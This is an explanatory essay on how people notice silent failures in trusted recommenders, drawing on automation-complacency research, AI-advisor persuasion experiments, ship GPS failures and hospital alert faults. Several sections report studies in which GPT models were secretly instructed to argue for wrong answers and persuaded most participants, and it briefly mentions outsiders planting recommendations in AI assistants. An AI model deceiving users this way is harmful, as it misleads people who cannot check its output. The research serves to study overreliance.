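# How people find out that a trusted recommendation system has gone wrong

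## What drift is and why users stop checking

A recommender is any system that chooses, ranks or proposes what a person sees or does next. Examples include navigation systems, search engines, the prompts in a doctor's software, social media feeds and AI assistants. People mostly follow their recommendations without checking them against anything else. A driver takes the route the app highlights, and someone with a headache reads the paragraph at the top of the search page and closes the tab. This saves a great deal of effort and does little harm as long as the recommender works well.

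To notice that a recommender has got worse, a person needs a reference, meaning an independent source or a record of past behaviour to compare with the present output. A taxi driver who has worked in the same town for twenty years has one in memory. A non-checking user, who acts on a recommendation without comparing it with any other source, has none. To that user, a route that is ten minutes longer than necessary looks the same as a good one, since both appear as a blue line ending at the right address.

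### Drift, degradation and manipulation

Drift is a change that makes a recommender serve its users worse than they believe it does. Suppose a restaurant app stops counting reviews from the past year without telling anyone. The app has drifted, because diners still treat the top of the list as this month's favourite. If the company had announced the change, diners could have allowed for it, and it would not be drift.

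Degradation is drift that nobody intended, caused, for example, by a bug or a bad update. If a map update drops a bridge, a navigation app may send drivers the long way round. Manipulation is drift that someone caused on purpose, either the system's owner or an outsider. A booking site manipulates its own ranking when it quietly moves hotels up the list because they pay more commission. A hotel manipulates that ranking from outside when it buys fake reviews. Outsiders can also plant recommendations in AI assistants.

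A silent failure leaves the output looking normal. A navigation app fails silently if it keeps drawing a neat route from a wrong position, whereas a driver would notice a grey screen at once. Something like this happened to the GPS of the cruise ship Royal Majesty before the ship ran aground in 1995. Degradation is sometimes obvious, but manipulation is nearly always silent, because a person who rigs a ranking has a strong reason to keep it looking normal.

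### Five dates and two lags

Five dates describe the course of any episode of drift. The table applies them to the missing bridge, with invented days.

| Date | What happens | The missing bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The drift begins to affect users | 1 March: the faulty map goes live |
| First visible sign | Evidence of the drift becomes visible to anyone, whether or not that person understands it | 4 March: a driver grumbles on a forum about an odd detour |
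| Recognition | Someone understands that the system has drifted | 20 March: an engineer compares the new map with the old one |
| Repair | The drift stops affecting users | 21 March: the company restores the bridge |
| Disclosure | The affected users learn what happened | 2 April: the company writes to drivers |

The detection lag is the time from onset to recognition, here 19 days. The disclosure lag is the time from recognition to disclosure, here 13 days. For the first three days of the detection lag, there was no visible sign of the problem. For the other 16, the evidence was visible but nobody interpreted it correctly. Better instruments might have shortened the first period, while shortening the second would have required only someone who read the forum and had the old map.

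The dates don't always come in this order. A company can accidentally repair a fault in a routine update before anyone knows it exists, and some episodes are never disclosed. In cases of manipulation, whoever caused the drift knew about it from the start, so the date of recognition is when someone who wasn't involved first notices the drift.

### Automation complacency

For decades, psychologists have studied the habit of not checking among pilots, plant operators and other people who supervise machines. They use the term automation complacency for the decline in people's monitoring of a system that has usually been right. A related term, automation bias, describes the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. This bias leads to errors of omission, as when a nurse misses a dangerous dose because no warning appeared, and errors of commission, as when a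 driver turns into a closed road because the app showed a left turn.

The standard review of this work, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, attributes both complacency and bias to how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Both experts and beginners show it, and simple practice does not eliminate it. The word "complacency" is therefore a little unfair, because it suggests a character flaw when people may just be busy.

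The classic demonstration is a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, published as *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in whenever it missed a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Those with the constant-reliability system caught far fewer of its failures, but the problem largely went away when monitoring the gauges was their only job.

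The most reliable systems therefore get the worst monitoring. If a recommender is wrong one time in ten, a person who checks twenty outputs finds about two errors and has a reason to keep checking. If it is wrong one time in a thousand, a person who checks five outputs every day will wait more than six months, on average, to find a single error. Each check that finds nothing makes checking seem more like a waste of time, so when a very good system drifts, its users have been out of the habit of checking for months.

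The volunteers in the simulator could see the gauges, but people who ask an AI assistant a question often have nothing similar to check. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference that makes. Psychology students first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and got about half right. Each student then discussed five of the questions in a chat window with "an advisor". This was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student on a question the student felt unsure about, and the researchers counted how many students switched to its answer.

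In one version of the experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the advisor that had been right in the previous four persuaded 95% of its students, while the advisor that had been wrong in all four persuaded 61%. In another version, 128 students saw no correct answers, and the two advisors persuaded 90% and 89% of their students, respectively.

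A follow-up made the test harder by making the last conversation about the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. With feedback, the advisor with a perfect record talked 67% of students out of their correct answer, and the one with the worst record talked 21% out of theirs. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. Students' trust was high in the first conversation and fell only when feedback exposed errors, whereas the researchers had predicted that it would build up slowly. Drift can therefore mislead new users as well as those who have grown used to a good system.

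The students without feedback could still use their own knowledge as a weak check on the advisor. On questions they felt sure about, it persuaded more of them when it argued for the truth. Although they had followed the always-wrong advisor, in a survey afterwards they rated it as wrong somewhat more often than the always-right one. The students who did get feedback could tell that the always-wrong advisor was unreliable, but they rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale), although the advisor was following instructions to mislead them. A user who notices drift may therefore still be unable to tell whether the system has degraded or is manipulating them.

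### How often people check AI output

Five conversations about physics puzzles differ from ordinary use, where the evidence depends heavily on the method. One method is to count clicks. Google now places an AI-written summary, with links to its sources, above the results of many searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025 and collected 68,879 searches, of which 12,593 produced a summary. People clicked on a source link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when no summary appeared. They were also more likely to end their browsing session on a page with a summary (26% against 16%).

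The summaries may not explain the whole gap between 8% and 15%, because longer searches and searches phrased as questions produce summaries more often, and people may treat those searches differently anyway. The 1% figure avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a comparison. But it misses people who already knew the answer or looked it up elsewhere, and many searches are not worth checking.

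Another approach is to read the conversations. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, from one week in January 2026. It used automated classifiers and found that users checked facts in 8.7% of the conversations and questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8%. Fact-checking was less common when Claude produced a finished object such as a document or a piece of code, at 5.5% compared with 9.2% in other conversations. One possible reason is that users are less suspicious of work that looks finished, in which case they may miss silent failures. But Anthropic could see only the conversations, so it would have missed checks that users made elsewhere, such as running the code or opening a textbook.

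People report much more care when they describe their own habits. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who use AI tools at work at least once a week. They described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically in 555 of them, or 59%. That figure covers more than checking, because "critical thinking" here included writing a careful prompt or fixing the tone of an email. When the respondents explained what they did, 114 of the 319 mentioned comparing the output with an outside source, and 23 mentioned looking up the references the AI had supplied.

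The survey also shows a pattern close to automation complacency in an office setting. Respondents rated their confidence in the AI for each task on a five-point scale, and each extra point went with roughly half the odds that they reported thinking critically. Higher confidence in their own ability to do the task went with higher odds. These are correlations in self-reports, so they don't show whether the confidence or the lack of scrutiny came first.

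The gap between 1% and 59% mostly reflects what each method can measure. The low figures come from observing people, and the high one comes from asking them. When the two disagree about a virtue like diligence, observation probably deserves more weight.

None of these measurements shows what people do when an answer is wrong, because nobody knew which answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, controlled which answers were wrong. They gave people seven puzzles that each had an obvious but wrong answer. Some participants could also choose to consult the model GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation.

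In the first study, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 had the assistant, which they consulted on a little over half of the puzzles. After consulting it, they adopted its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong, so people did worse with a faulty assistant than with none. People with the assistant were also more confident than those who worked alone (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not reliably fall as faulty answers increased.

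Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", in which a person stops constructing an answer and adopts the machine's. In a later study with 450 people, they reduced it by paying some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, plus a lottery, and telling them immediately whether they had been right. The share who rejected wrong advice after asking for it rose from 20% to 42%. Participants still accepted most of the wrong advice, and because payment and feedback came together, the study can't separate their effects. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that this suppression occurs even when the advice is wrong and people stand to gain from accuracy. The AI in that experiment was wrong on almost every question, so the effect of a mostly reliable one is still untested.

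The chat-window experiments used models that are no longer current, but this matters less than it might seem because the researchers chose which answers the models defended. The errors therefore didn't result from weak models, and a stronger model would probably be at least as persuasive when defending a wrong answer.

### Who pays for a check

Laziness is not the only possible explanation for this. Shaw and Nave note that it can be sensible to defer to a system that is usually better than you, and simple arithmetic supports them.

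Let *c* be the cost of checking one recommendation, *p* the probability that the recommendation is wrong, *d* the probability that a check would reveal the error, and *L* the loss from acting on it. A check is worth making, for the person who makes it, only if

*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*

Suppose a driver can compare the route with a second app, which takes two minutes and catches four errors out of five. If one route in 200 is badly wrong and a bad route wastes an hour, the check saves an average of 1/200 × 0.8 × 60 minutes, or about a quarter of a minute, so it isn't worth doing. At those rates, a bad route would have to waste more than eight hours to justify a two-minute check.

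Several of the obstacles that Lee and colleagues collected fit this inequality. Lack of time, which 44 of the 319 respondents mentioned, raises *c*. One of them worked in sales and risked losing their job if they missed a daily quota. Another 58 had trouble inspecting the AI's answers, often because they didn't know the subject well enough, and that lowers *d*. People tend to ask about things they don't know, so *d* is likely to be low when they rely on the answer most.

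The driver doesn't know the true error rate, *p*, and has only an impression of it, formed while the system was working well. Suppose drift raises the rate from one route in 200 to one in 20. A check would now save 2.4 minutes on average, so checking has become worthwhile. But the driver's impression of *p* hasn't changed, because only checks or feedback could change it, and the driver has neither. The driver therefore continues not to check, although this was reasonable only before the drift began.

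The inequality also leaves out everybody else. A fault in a popular recommender usually affects many people at once, so a check by one of them can help the rest. Let *N* be the number of other users, *r* the probability that a check leads to an earlier repair, and *s* the average amount that the earlier repair saves each of them. For the population as a whole, a check is worth making if

*c* < *p* × *d* × *L* + *r* × *N* × *s*

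If there are a million other drivers, an earlier repair saves each of them one minute, and the check has only a one in 100,000 chance of bringing the repair forward, the new term is ten minutes. The two-minute check was a waste for the driver alone, but when everyone's time is counted it saves, on average, about five times as much time as it takes. The driver still won't make it, because the driver spends the two minutes and other people get nearly all of the ten.

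Economists would call checking a shared recommender a public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they contribute, so each person does best by leaving it to someone else. In a survey by Lee and colleagues, one respondent who used ChatGPT to write marketing campaigns explained that verification "is handled by another part of the team". That works when there is another part of the team to do it, but users of a public recommender may all assume that someone is checking when no one is.

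The population needs only a modest number of checks, as long as the results reach someone able to act on them. A thousand drivers who find the same missing bridge add little to what the first one found, and a driver who spots the fault but just takes another road helps no one else (*r* is then zero). A sentinel is a person or program that checks a sample of outputs on behalf of users who do not, and reports the results to someone who can act on them.

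The number of checks a sentinel needs depends on the recommender. A navigation app's error about a missing bridge is the same for every driver, so one good comparison is enough to find it. An AI assistant writes a new answer for each person and is sometimes wrong even when it hasn't drifted, so telling drift from ordinary error takes a pool of checked answers from before and after the suspected change.

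## A ship's GPS that lost its signal: the Royal Majesty, 1995

Unlike most users of a recommender, the officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had several other ways to check the ship's position within a few steps of them, and using them was part of their job. They still followed a wrong position for a day and a half, until the ship ran onto a shoal off Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

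### How the position went wrong

The ship left St. George's, Bermuda, just after noon on 9 June, bound for Boston, 677 nautical miles away. (A nautical mile is 1.85 km, and all miles below are nautical.) About half an hour later, the navigator compared the position from the GPS receiver with the one from Loran-C, an older system that used radio stations on land. The two positions agreed to within about a mile.

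At 12:52, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose from its connector. The signal returned briefly at 13:09 and disappeared for good less than three minutes later. Without it, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its speed and its compass heading. If a ship steers due north at 14 knots (14 nautical miles an hour) for an hour, dead reckoning puts it 14 nautical miles north of where it started. The method leaves out the sideways push of wind and current, so the error grows until someone corrects the position using another source.

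The officers had set the autopilot to follow a planned track. Normally, if the wind pushed the ship west, the GPS position moved west too and the autopilot steered back. The dead-reckoned position didn't account for wind or sea, so the autopilot didn't correct for them. They carried the ship west-southwest by about half a mile an hour, while its symbol on the screen stayed on the planned line. When the ship grounded, it was about 17 miles from where its officers believed it was.

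The onset was therefore 12:52 on 9 June. The ship grounded at 22:25 on 10 June, and the captain immediately had the GPS checked against the Loran-C, so the detection lag was just over 33 and a half hours. The NTSB gives "more than 34 hours", which fits the time since departure better than the time since the cable failed. In tests after the accident, the receiver marked the failure on its screen within three seconds of a break in the cable, so the evidence was visible for almost the whole lag and nobody acted on it.

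The passengers heard within about an hour that they were aground, and one of them reached the Coast Guard by mobile phone before the master did. Operators of other ships with similar equipment had to wait 60 days, until 9 August, for the NTSB to issue an urgent warning.

### Why no alarm reached the crew

The receiver signaled the failure with a one-second chirp, about as loud as a wristwatch's, and then displayed "SOL" (no valid satellite solution) and "DR" (dead reckoning) in small characters on a screen 3.5 inches wide. It stood in the chart room behind the main console, where the officer on watch probably couldn't hear it. It also had a connection for a loud external alarm, but the installer had left it unused. All the watch officers knew what the two abbreviations meant, and every hour they copied the ship's coordinates from that screen onto a paper chart, but they all testified that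 they had not seen "SOL" or "DR".

The autopilot missed the change for a different reason. The receiver sent it positions in a standard data format that had no agreed way to identify a GPS receiver running on dead reckoning. Raytheon, which made the receiver, therefore designed it to label all its positions as GPS and to change a separate status field from "valid" to "invalid" when it lost the satellite signal. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a receiver that had lost the signal to send blanks, stop sending or repeat the same position, and its engineers had not programmed the autopilot to read the status field. The NTSB concluded that they should have, and that the format needed an explicit label for dead reckoning.

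The autopilot also had a comparison alarm, which sounded loudly if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoned estimate. This was a good test while the GPS was working, because the two positions came from different data. Once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, both came from the same compass and speed log. By the end, each was wrong by about 17 miles in the same direction, so the difference between them was close to zero. Another alarm, for straying more than 200 metres from the planned track, did not sound because it also used the false position.

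The officers had some reason to rely on the comparison alarm. The ship's GPS reception used to falter for a few minutes at a time, and when it did, the map on the radar screen jumped about and the alarm usually sounded. In February 1995, the company moved the antenna to improve reception. The antenna cable then ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where crew members sometimes walked, although the NTSB could not establish what pulled it loose. The crew had learned to expect obvious warnings of GPS trouble, but a complete loss of signal produced less warning than a weak signal did. The investigators also blamed what amounts to automation complacency after more than three years of good service, and cited the flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh.

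The depth alarm did not depend on the GPS. At sea, the officers normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel. In port they set it to zero so that it wouldn't sound constantly, and on this voyage nobody set it back. Set to 3 metres, it might have given them as much as 40 minutes' warning.

### The signs that the ship was in the wrong place

The Loran-C showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The autopilot could use either the GPS or the Loran-C but could not compare them. The officers regarded the Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed, but a backup helps only if someone knows that the GPS has failed. The chief officer testified that he compared the two positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to believe,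 because the gap would have been around 14 miles by then if the ship had drifted at a steady rate. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

The master tried to confirm the position by other means. He asked the chief officer three times about the BA buoy, which marks the entrance to the shipping lanes for Boston. At about 18:45, a target appeared on the radar when and where the chief officer expected the buoy. He couldn't see it in the glare of the setting sun, but he told the master that the ship had passed the buoy. The target was probably a different buoy, 15 miles from the BA, that marked a wreck. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy, the BB, but twice told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had failed to pick up the buoy.

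The master had asked for a sighting that did not depend on the GPS, but the second officer reported one based on the GPS position. The master later said that his two reasons for not checking the position himself were the reported buoys and the map on the radar screen, which also came from the GPS.

Meanwhile, at about 20:30, one of the lookouts reported a yellow light, and soon afterwards both reported several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket and were not normally visible from the shipping lanes. Soon after 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged every report but did nothing. The master had visited the bridge twice that evening, but nobody had told him about the lights.

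Two fishing crews had also noticed the ship. At 20:42, one of them tried to call the "cruise boat" on the radio channel for calls and emergencies. The other crew had been watching it on radar for half an hour, and the two discussed it in Portuguese. "He is very wrong," one fisherman said. Someone interrupted in English and told them to change channels because this one was for distress calls. A company spokesperson later said this was possibly the second officer, but the NTSB could not confirm it. One of the crews then called the ship twice more and gave its position, but got no answer.

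These crews were the first people known to have recognised that the ship was in the wrong place, nearly 32 hours after the GPS lost its signal and an hour and 43 minutes before the grounding. They could tell from their experience of which ships use those waters, though they had no way of knowing that a GPS receiver had failed. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer did not respond, since the calls did not sound urgent and the ship had drifted so far that the position they gave was 17 miles from where he believed he was, which made the warning sound as if it was meant for another ship.

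At about 22:20 the ship lurched, and the master ran to the bridge. The only radar in use was set to a range of 6 miles. He switched on the other one, set it to 12 miles, and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond.

### One position on every screen: the Rosco Poplar, 2022

After the accident, the NTSB called for standards that would make bridge systems take positions from several independent receivers and compare them. Twenty-five years later, a ship could still comply with international requirements without doing this. One such ship, the 225-metre bulk carrier Rosco Poplar, passed less than 200 metres from Bond Reef, part of Australia's Great Barrier Reef, on 4 May 2022. Ships normally keep about 1,500 metres away. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reported on the case in *Near grounding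 of Rosco Poplar* (2024).

The ship had three GPS receivers, but a manual switch allowed only one at a time to supply the bridge. The selected receiver fed both electronic charts, both radars and the AIS, a transponder that broadcasts a ship's position to other ships and to the shore. Between 02:18 and 02:35 the receiver began to send false positions, probably because of a faulty antenna. It continued to report good accuracy, so no alarm sounded.

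Three apparent checks then confirmed the false position. The pilot, a local expert who had come aboard to guide the ship through the reef, had brought a portable unit with its own GPS receiver. Once he plugged it into the AIS, it displayed the ship's false position instead of the one from its own receiver, but he believed it was still independent. At 03:01, the second mate checked the ship's position against a lighthouse, but he took the lighthouse's distance and bearing from the electronic chart, which had calculated them from the false position. On shore, a traffic service followed the ship through its AIS broadcasts. An incident report that ATSB (2024) released records the ship as "tracking in centre of channel" at 03:11, when it had been in dangerous water for about 15 minutes.

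All three were second displays. A second display repeats data from the same source, so its agreement shows only that the data were copied correctly. An independent reference gets its answer in a way that the suspected fault does not affect. The test is whether an error in the source would make the check wrong in the same way. In the inequality for when a check is worth making, *d*, the chance that the check reveals the error, is roughly zero for a second display. A second display can also do harm. The ATSB thought that the portable unit might have misled the pilot into believing that the electronic charts were right. The same test applies when someone checks one AI assistant against another.

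The crew had independent references for checking the ship's position. The radar showed another ship ahead, the Camellia Island, and by 02:35 its echo no longer lined up with its AIS position. Investigators used this mismatch to date the fault, but nobody on the bridge was using the radar to check the position. A lighthouse also showed a white light to ships in safe water and a red light to ships in danger, and the Rosco Poplar had entered the red zone by about 02:56. The master noticed another light, the beacon on Bond Reef, moving until it was almost dead ahead, but he assumed it was something else and did not ask the pilot.

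At 03:11, the pilot noticed that the lighthouse was showing red and ordered a turn away from the reef. About a minute later the GPS position vanished, setting off alarms. The correct position returned after 36 seconds, and the ship's symbol jumped 1,704 metres east. The danger had gone unnoticed for between 37 and 53 minutes, depending on when the fault began.

This ship probably escaped because the person who saw the warning light knew what it meant and could act on it himself. The pilot had made 1,684 trips through this channel and didn't need to calculate anything to understand a red light there. On the Royal Majesty, the lookouts had to report what they saw to an officer who trusted the map, and he would have had to look up the lights on a chart. A narrow channel also has more to look at than the open ocean, where the Royal Majesty spent its first day. The ship was also lucky, because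 the pilot might have been too late if he had looked up a few minutes later.

Correct data can be hard to recognise after a long run of false data. When the GPS recovered, the shore service's computer immediately raised a grounding alert. The operator saw that the ship appeared to jump sideways and assumed the software was at fault. It took 23 minutes to reach the pilot and learn that the ship really had been next to the reef.

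Australia also checked its pilots by having experienced colleagues accompany them and grade their work. This pilot had passed four of these assessments since 2015 without criticism. The ATSB examined 490 assessments by 30 assessors and found no fails. Two assessors had done 7.7% of the assessments but recorded 58% of the deficiencies, while twelve had recorded none. The regulator had not looked for such patterns, mainly because so few deficiencies were reported. An assessor who finds no deficiencies may not be looking hard enough, and comparing assessors is one way to find out.

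### False signals sent on purpose

Both ships suffered degradation, but outsiders can also manipulate GPS by spoofing. They send counterfeit signals, from which the receiver calculates a plausible but false position. Jamming drowns out satellite signals with noise, so the receiver normally loses its position and the loss is obvious. Spoofing is therefore much more likely than jamming to cause a silent failure.

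On 10 May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near the port of Jeddah. The ship-tracking company Pole Star Global concluded that GPS interference caused the grounding, according to India Seatrade News' *Pole Star confirms GPS interference caused MSC ANTONIA grounding*. The company's analyst called the interference jamming, but described spoofing, in which a ship takes false signals for genuine ones. The shipping association BIMCO is more cautious and writes that a container ship "allegedly" ran aground that month after spoofing.

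Crews on other ships recognised the interference first. On 9 May, the day before the MSC Antonia ran aground, UK Maritime Trade Operations, a British centre that collects reports from merchant ships, said that several crews had reported GPS disruption in the Red Sea lasting hours, according to gCaptain (2025). Like the warnings from fishing crews off Nantucket, these reports did not prevent the grounding. Analysts worked out what had happened only afterwards, by comparing a satellite image of the ship with the positions it had been broadcasting.

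Comparing reports from several ships can also help distinguish a false signal from faulty equipment, which a crew cannot do from its own screen alone. A false signal can mislead every ship within range, while a broken antenna misleads only one. The maker of the Rosco Poplar's receiver had raised spoofing as a possible cause, but no other ship in the area reported an error, and the ATSB concluded that the antenna was the likely cause.

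Technicians later rewired the Rosco Poplar so that different instruments could use different GPS receivers. This protects against a faulty antenna but does much less against spoofing, because a false signal can fool all the receivers at once. Let *q* be the probability that any one receiver develops a fault on a voyage, and *s* the probability that the ship meets a false signal that fools them all. If the faults are independent and both probabilities are small, the probability that all *n* receivers are wrong is about

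*q*ⁿ + *s*

Suppose *q* is 1 in 100 and *s* is 1 in 1,000. Going from one receiver to three cuts the first term from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, but the total never falls below 1 in 1,000. Receivers that fail independently in one way can still be no more help than a second display against another kind of failure. To reduce the second term, a ship needs a reference that works differently, such as radar, a depth sounder or a view of the coast.

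In some waters *s* is no longer small. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) reports disrupted navigation on about 1,000 ships in the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman. The laboratory's Todd Humphreys points out that many ships use only the original civilian GPS signal, which is easy to jam or spoof with freely available tools. The law firm HFW attributes the interference to the outbreak of war and to defensive measures that affect GPS signals, so many of the ships may not be the intended targets.

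Crews who do check other sources can catch a deception quickly. The tanker owners' association INTERTANKO describes a false AIS broadcast that put a nonexistent ship on a crew's display. The false ship moved like a real one, and avoiding it would have taken the crew's own ship into Iranian waters. But the radar showed no echo at its reported position, and the crew saw nothing there through binoculars.

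## Hospital alerts that stopped firing: Brigham and Women's Hospital

Hospital software can go wrong by showing nothing, which leaves staff without an output to check, whereas a ship's crew can compare a false position on the screen with the radar or the view from the bridge. Clinical decision support is the part of a patient-record system that prompts doctors and nurses as they work, for example to order an overdue test or to avoid a drug that the patient is allergic to. Many of these prompts, or alerts, come from simple rules, each of which is a list of conditions. When a doctor opens a patient's record, the software checks the record against the list. If every condition holds, the alert appears, and hospital staff say that it has "fired".

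*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigates four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The hospital had built its own outpatient record system, so the researchers could read the source code and count how often each alert fired each day. All four faults were cases of degradation. Two made alerts disappear, and two made them appear for patients who didn't need them.

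### A drug with a new number

Amiodarone treats irregular heartbeats, but it often causes an underactive thyroid. The hospital therefore wanted everyone on the drug to have a thyroid test once a year. The alert fired if a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year.

The software identified amiodarone by the number 40. In November 2009, a change in another system gave the drug the number 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old number in their records, so their alerts continued. The rule missed only patients who started the drug after the change. Because alerts applied only after a year on the drug, the fault had no effect until about November 2010. The number of alerts then fell gradually as some of the earlier patients stopped taking amiodarone and newer patients passed their first year on it without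 triggering alerts.

In February 2013, Adam Wright was demonstrating the record system for a study comparing several vendors' products, and picked the amiodarone alert as an example. It did not appear for several test patients whose records should have triggered it. The hospital's staff traced the problem to the drug code, and the alert was working again the next day.

The rule had been wrong for 39 months, but patients could first have been affected in November 2010, about 27 months before the fault was detected. To estimate how many alerts were missing, the researchers fitted a linear model to the daily counts from before and after the fault, allowing for growth over time and for quiet weekends. The model predicted 33,293 alerts during the fault, but only 23,519 fired, so about 29% were missing. Probably far fewer than 9,774 patients were affected, because one patient can trigger the same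 alert many times. Wright and colleagues don't mention any notice to those patients or their doctors. Their paper appeared in March 2016, about three years after the demonstration.

### A lead test for two-year-olds

After this discovery, the researchers graphed the daily firings of all 201 active alerts. One alert, which reminded doctors to test two-year-olds for lead, stood out immediately. Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children. The alert's firings had dropped abruptly in 2009, then stopped, and resumed abruptly in 2011. Similar alerts for children aged one, three and four had worked throughout.

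Someone had added two conditions to the rule, one about the child's sex and one about whether the child smoked, without specifying which answers should count. The software treated the unfinished conditions as false, so the alert could not fire. The researchers suspect that an engineer meant to edit another rule and opened this one by mistake. If so, any tests would have covered the other rule. The fault suppressed an estimated 176,708 alerts over 850 days.

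Someone later removed the two conditions, but nobody recorded either edit in the log that engineers were supposed to fill in by hand. A software fault made the automatic log useless for reconstructing the changes, so the researchers had to restore backup tapes from a month before and a month after the fault to see what the rule had looked like.

The detection lag is uncertain because nobody knows why the conditions were removed. If the person who removed them understood the fault, the lag was at most 850 days. Otherwise, the researchers were the first to recognise the fault, more than three years after it began and more than a year after it ended.

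### Mammograms for a baby boy

People noticed the faults that produced extra alerts much faster. During a software upgrade, programmers tidied the code that handled reminders, to stop variables with common names from interfering with each other. They didn't expect the reminders to change, but alerts began to appear for the wrong patients, often several times. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed reminders for a mammogram, a Pap smear and cholesterol screening. Alerts fired 1,240,017 times across the system, compared with the 380,835 that the researchers' model predicted. Many users reported the problem immediately, and the hospital fixed it within a few days.

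In 2012, an alert for patients with coronary artery disease malfunctioned. It was meant to suggest an antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, for those who weren't taking one, and it relied on a separate service to identify which drugs were antiplatelets. After a server restart, a database fault made the service report that no drugs were antiplatelets, so the alert fired for every patient with the disease, including those already on aspirin. Users began to complain almost at once, but the teams responsible took weeks to find and fix the cause. Most of the extra alerts fired after people had noticed the problem but before it was fixed.

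In their methods section, Wright and colleagues list both of these among the faults they found by examining alert data, but their case descriptions show that users noticed both faults first.

### Why a missing alert is harder to notice

A doctor who sees a mammogram reminder in a baby boy's record can reject it at a glance because it obviously doesn't fit the patient. When a thyroid alert fails to appear, the screen looks the same as it would if the patient's tests were up to date. To notice the failure, the doctor would have to remember that the alert exists and know that this patient is due for a test. Doctors who already know that don't need the alert, so those who depend on it most are the least likely to notice that it's missing.

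The four Brigham cases fit this explanation, but they don't prove it, because the faults that users noticed were also much larger.

| Alert | Missing or extra alerts | Approximate number per day | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test | 9,774 missing | 12, counting from November 2010 | A researcher giving a demonstration |
| Lead test | 176,708 missing | 208 | Researchers looking at graphs, if nobody did earlier |
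| All alerts, after the upgrade | 859,182 extra | Hundreds of thousands | Many users, immediately |
| Antiplatelet drug | 69,592 extra | 3,700 | Users, almost immediately |

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, a 2018 collection of cases by Wright, Ai and colleagues, includes one from another hospital that helps to separate the two explanations. When a doctor ordered a scan, the hospital's software sent the details to an outside service, which judged whether the scan was appropriate. A connection fault blocked the replies for four days, and an alert that normally fired more than 1,000 times a day didn't fire at all. The hospital received no complaints. An automatic monitor caught the fault, so users had only four days to notice it, but the Brigham's users had reported the antiplatelet alert in less time than that. Some doctors may also have noticed that the alert had stopped and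 been glad of it.

Extra alerts can also escape notice if there are few of them. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) describes an alert for heart patients at Oregon Health and Science University that normally fired about 200 times a month. In October 2010, someone edited its list of drugs and the count at least doubled, but nobody reported the change. Doctors also object to an alert only if it looks wrong, so their complaints would not expose a plausible prompt like the one that an opioid maker paid the software company Practice Fusion to add.

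### What hospitals learn from their users

For their 2018 taxonomy, Wright and colleagues collected 68 examples of malfunctions from 14 sites across the United States, using interviews, a survey and their own analysis of alert data.

| How the malfunction came to light | Cases |
|---|---|
| A user reported it | 37 |
| Someone reviewed how often alerts had fired | 17 |
| Someone read the reasons users gave for dismissing alerts | 5 |
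| Testing | 5 |
| Other ways | 4 |

In 33 of the cases an alert fired when it shouldn't have, and in 18 it failed to fire when it should have. The rest mostly involved the wrong text or the wrong suggested action. Interviews and surveys can find only faults that someone has already noticed, so these figures don't establish that false alerts are nearly twice as common as missing ones. Some cases also came from the researchers' own analysis of alert data, so the hospitals probably depended on their users to find faults even more than the table suggests.

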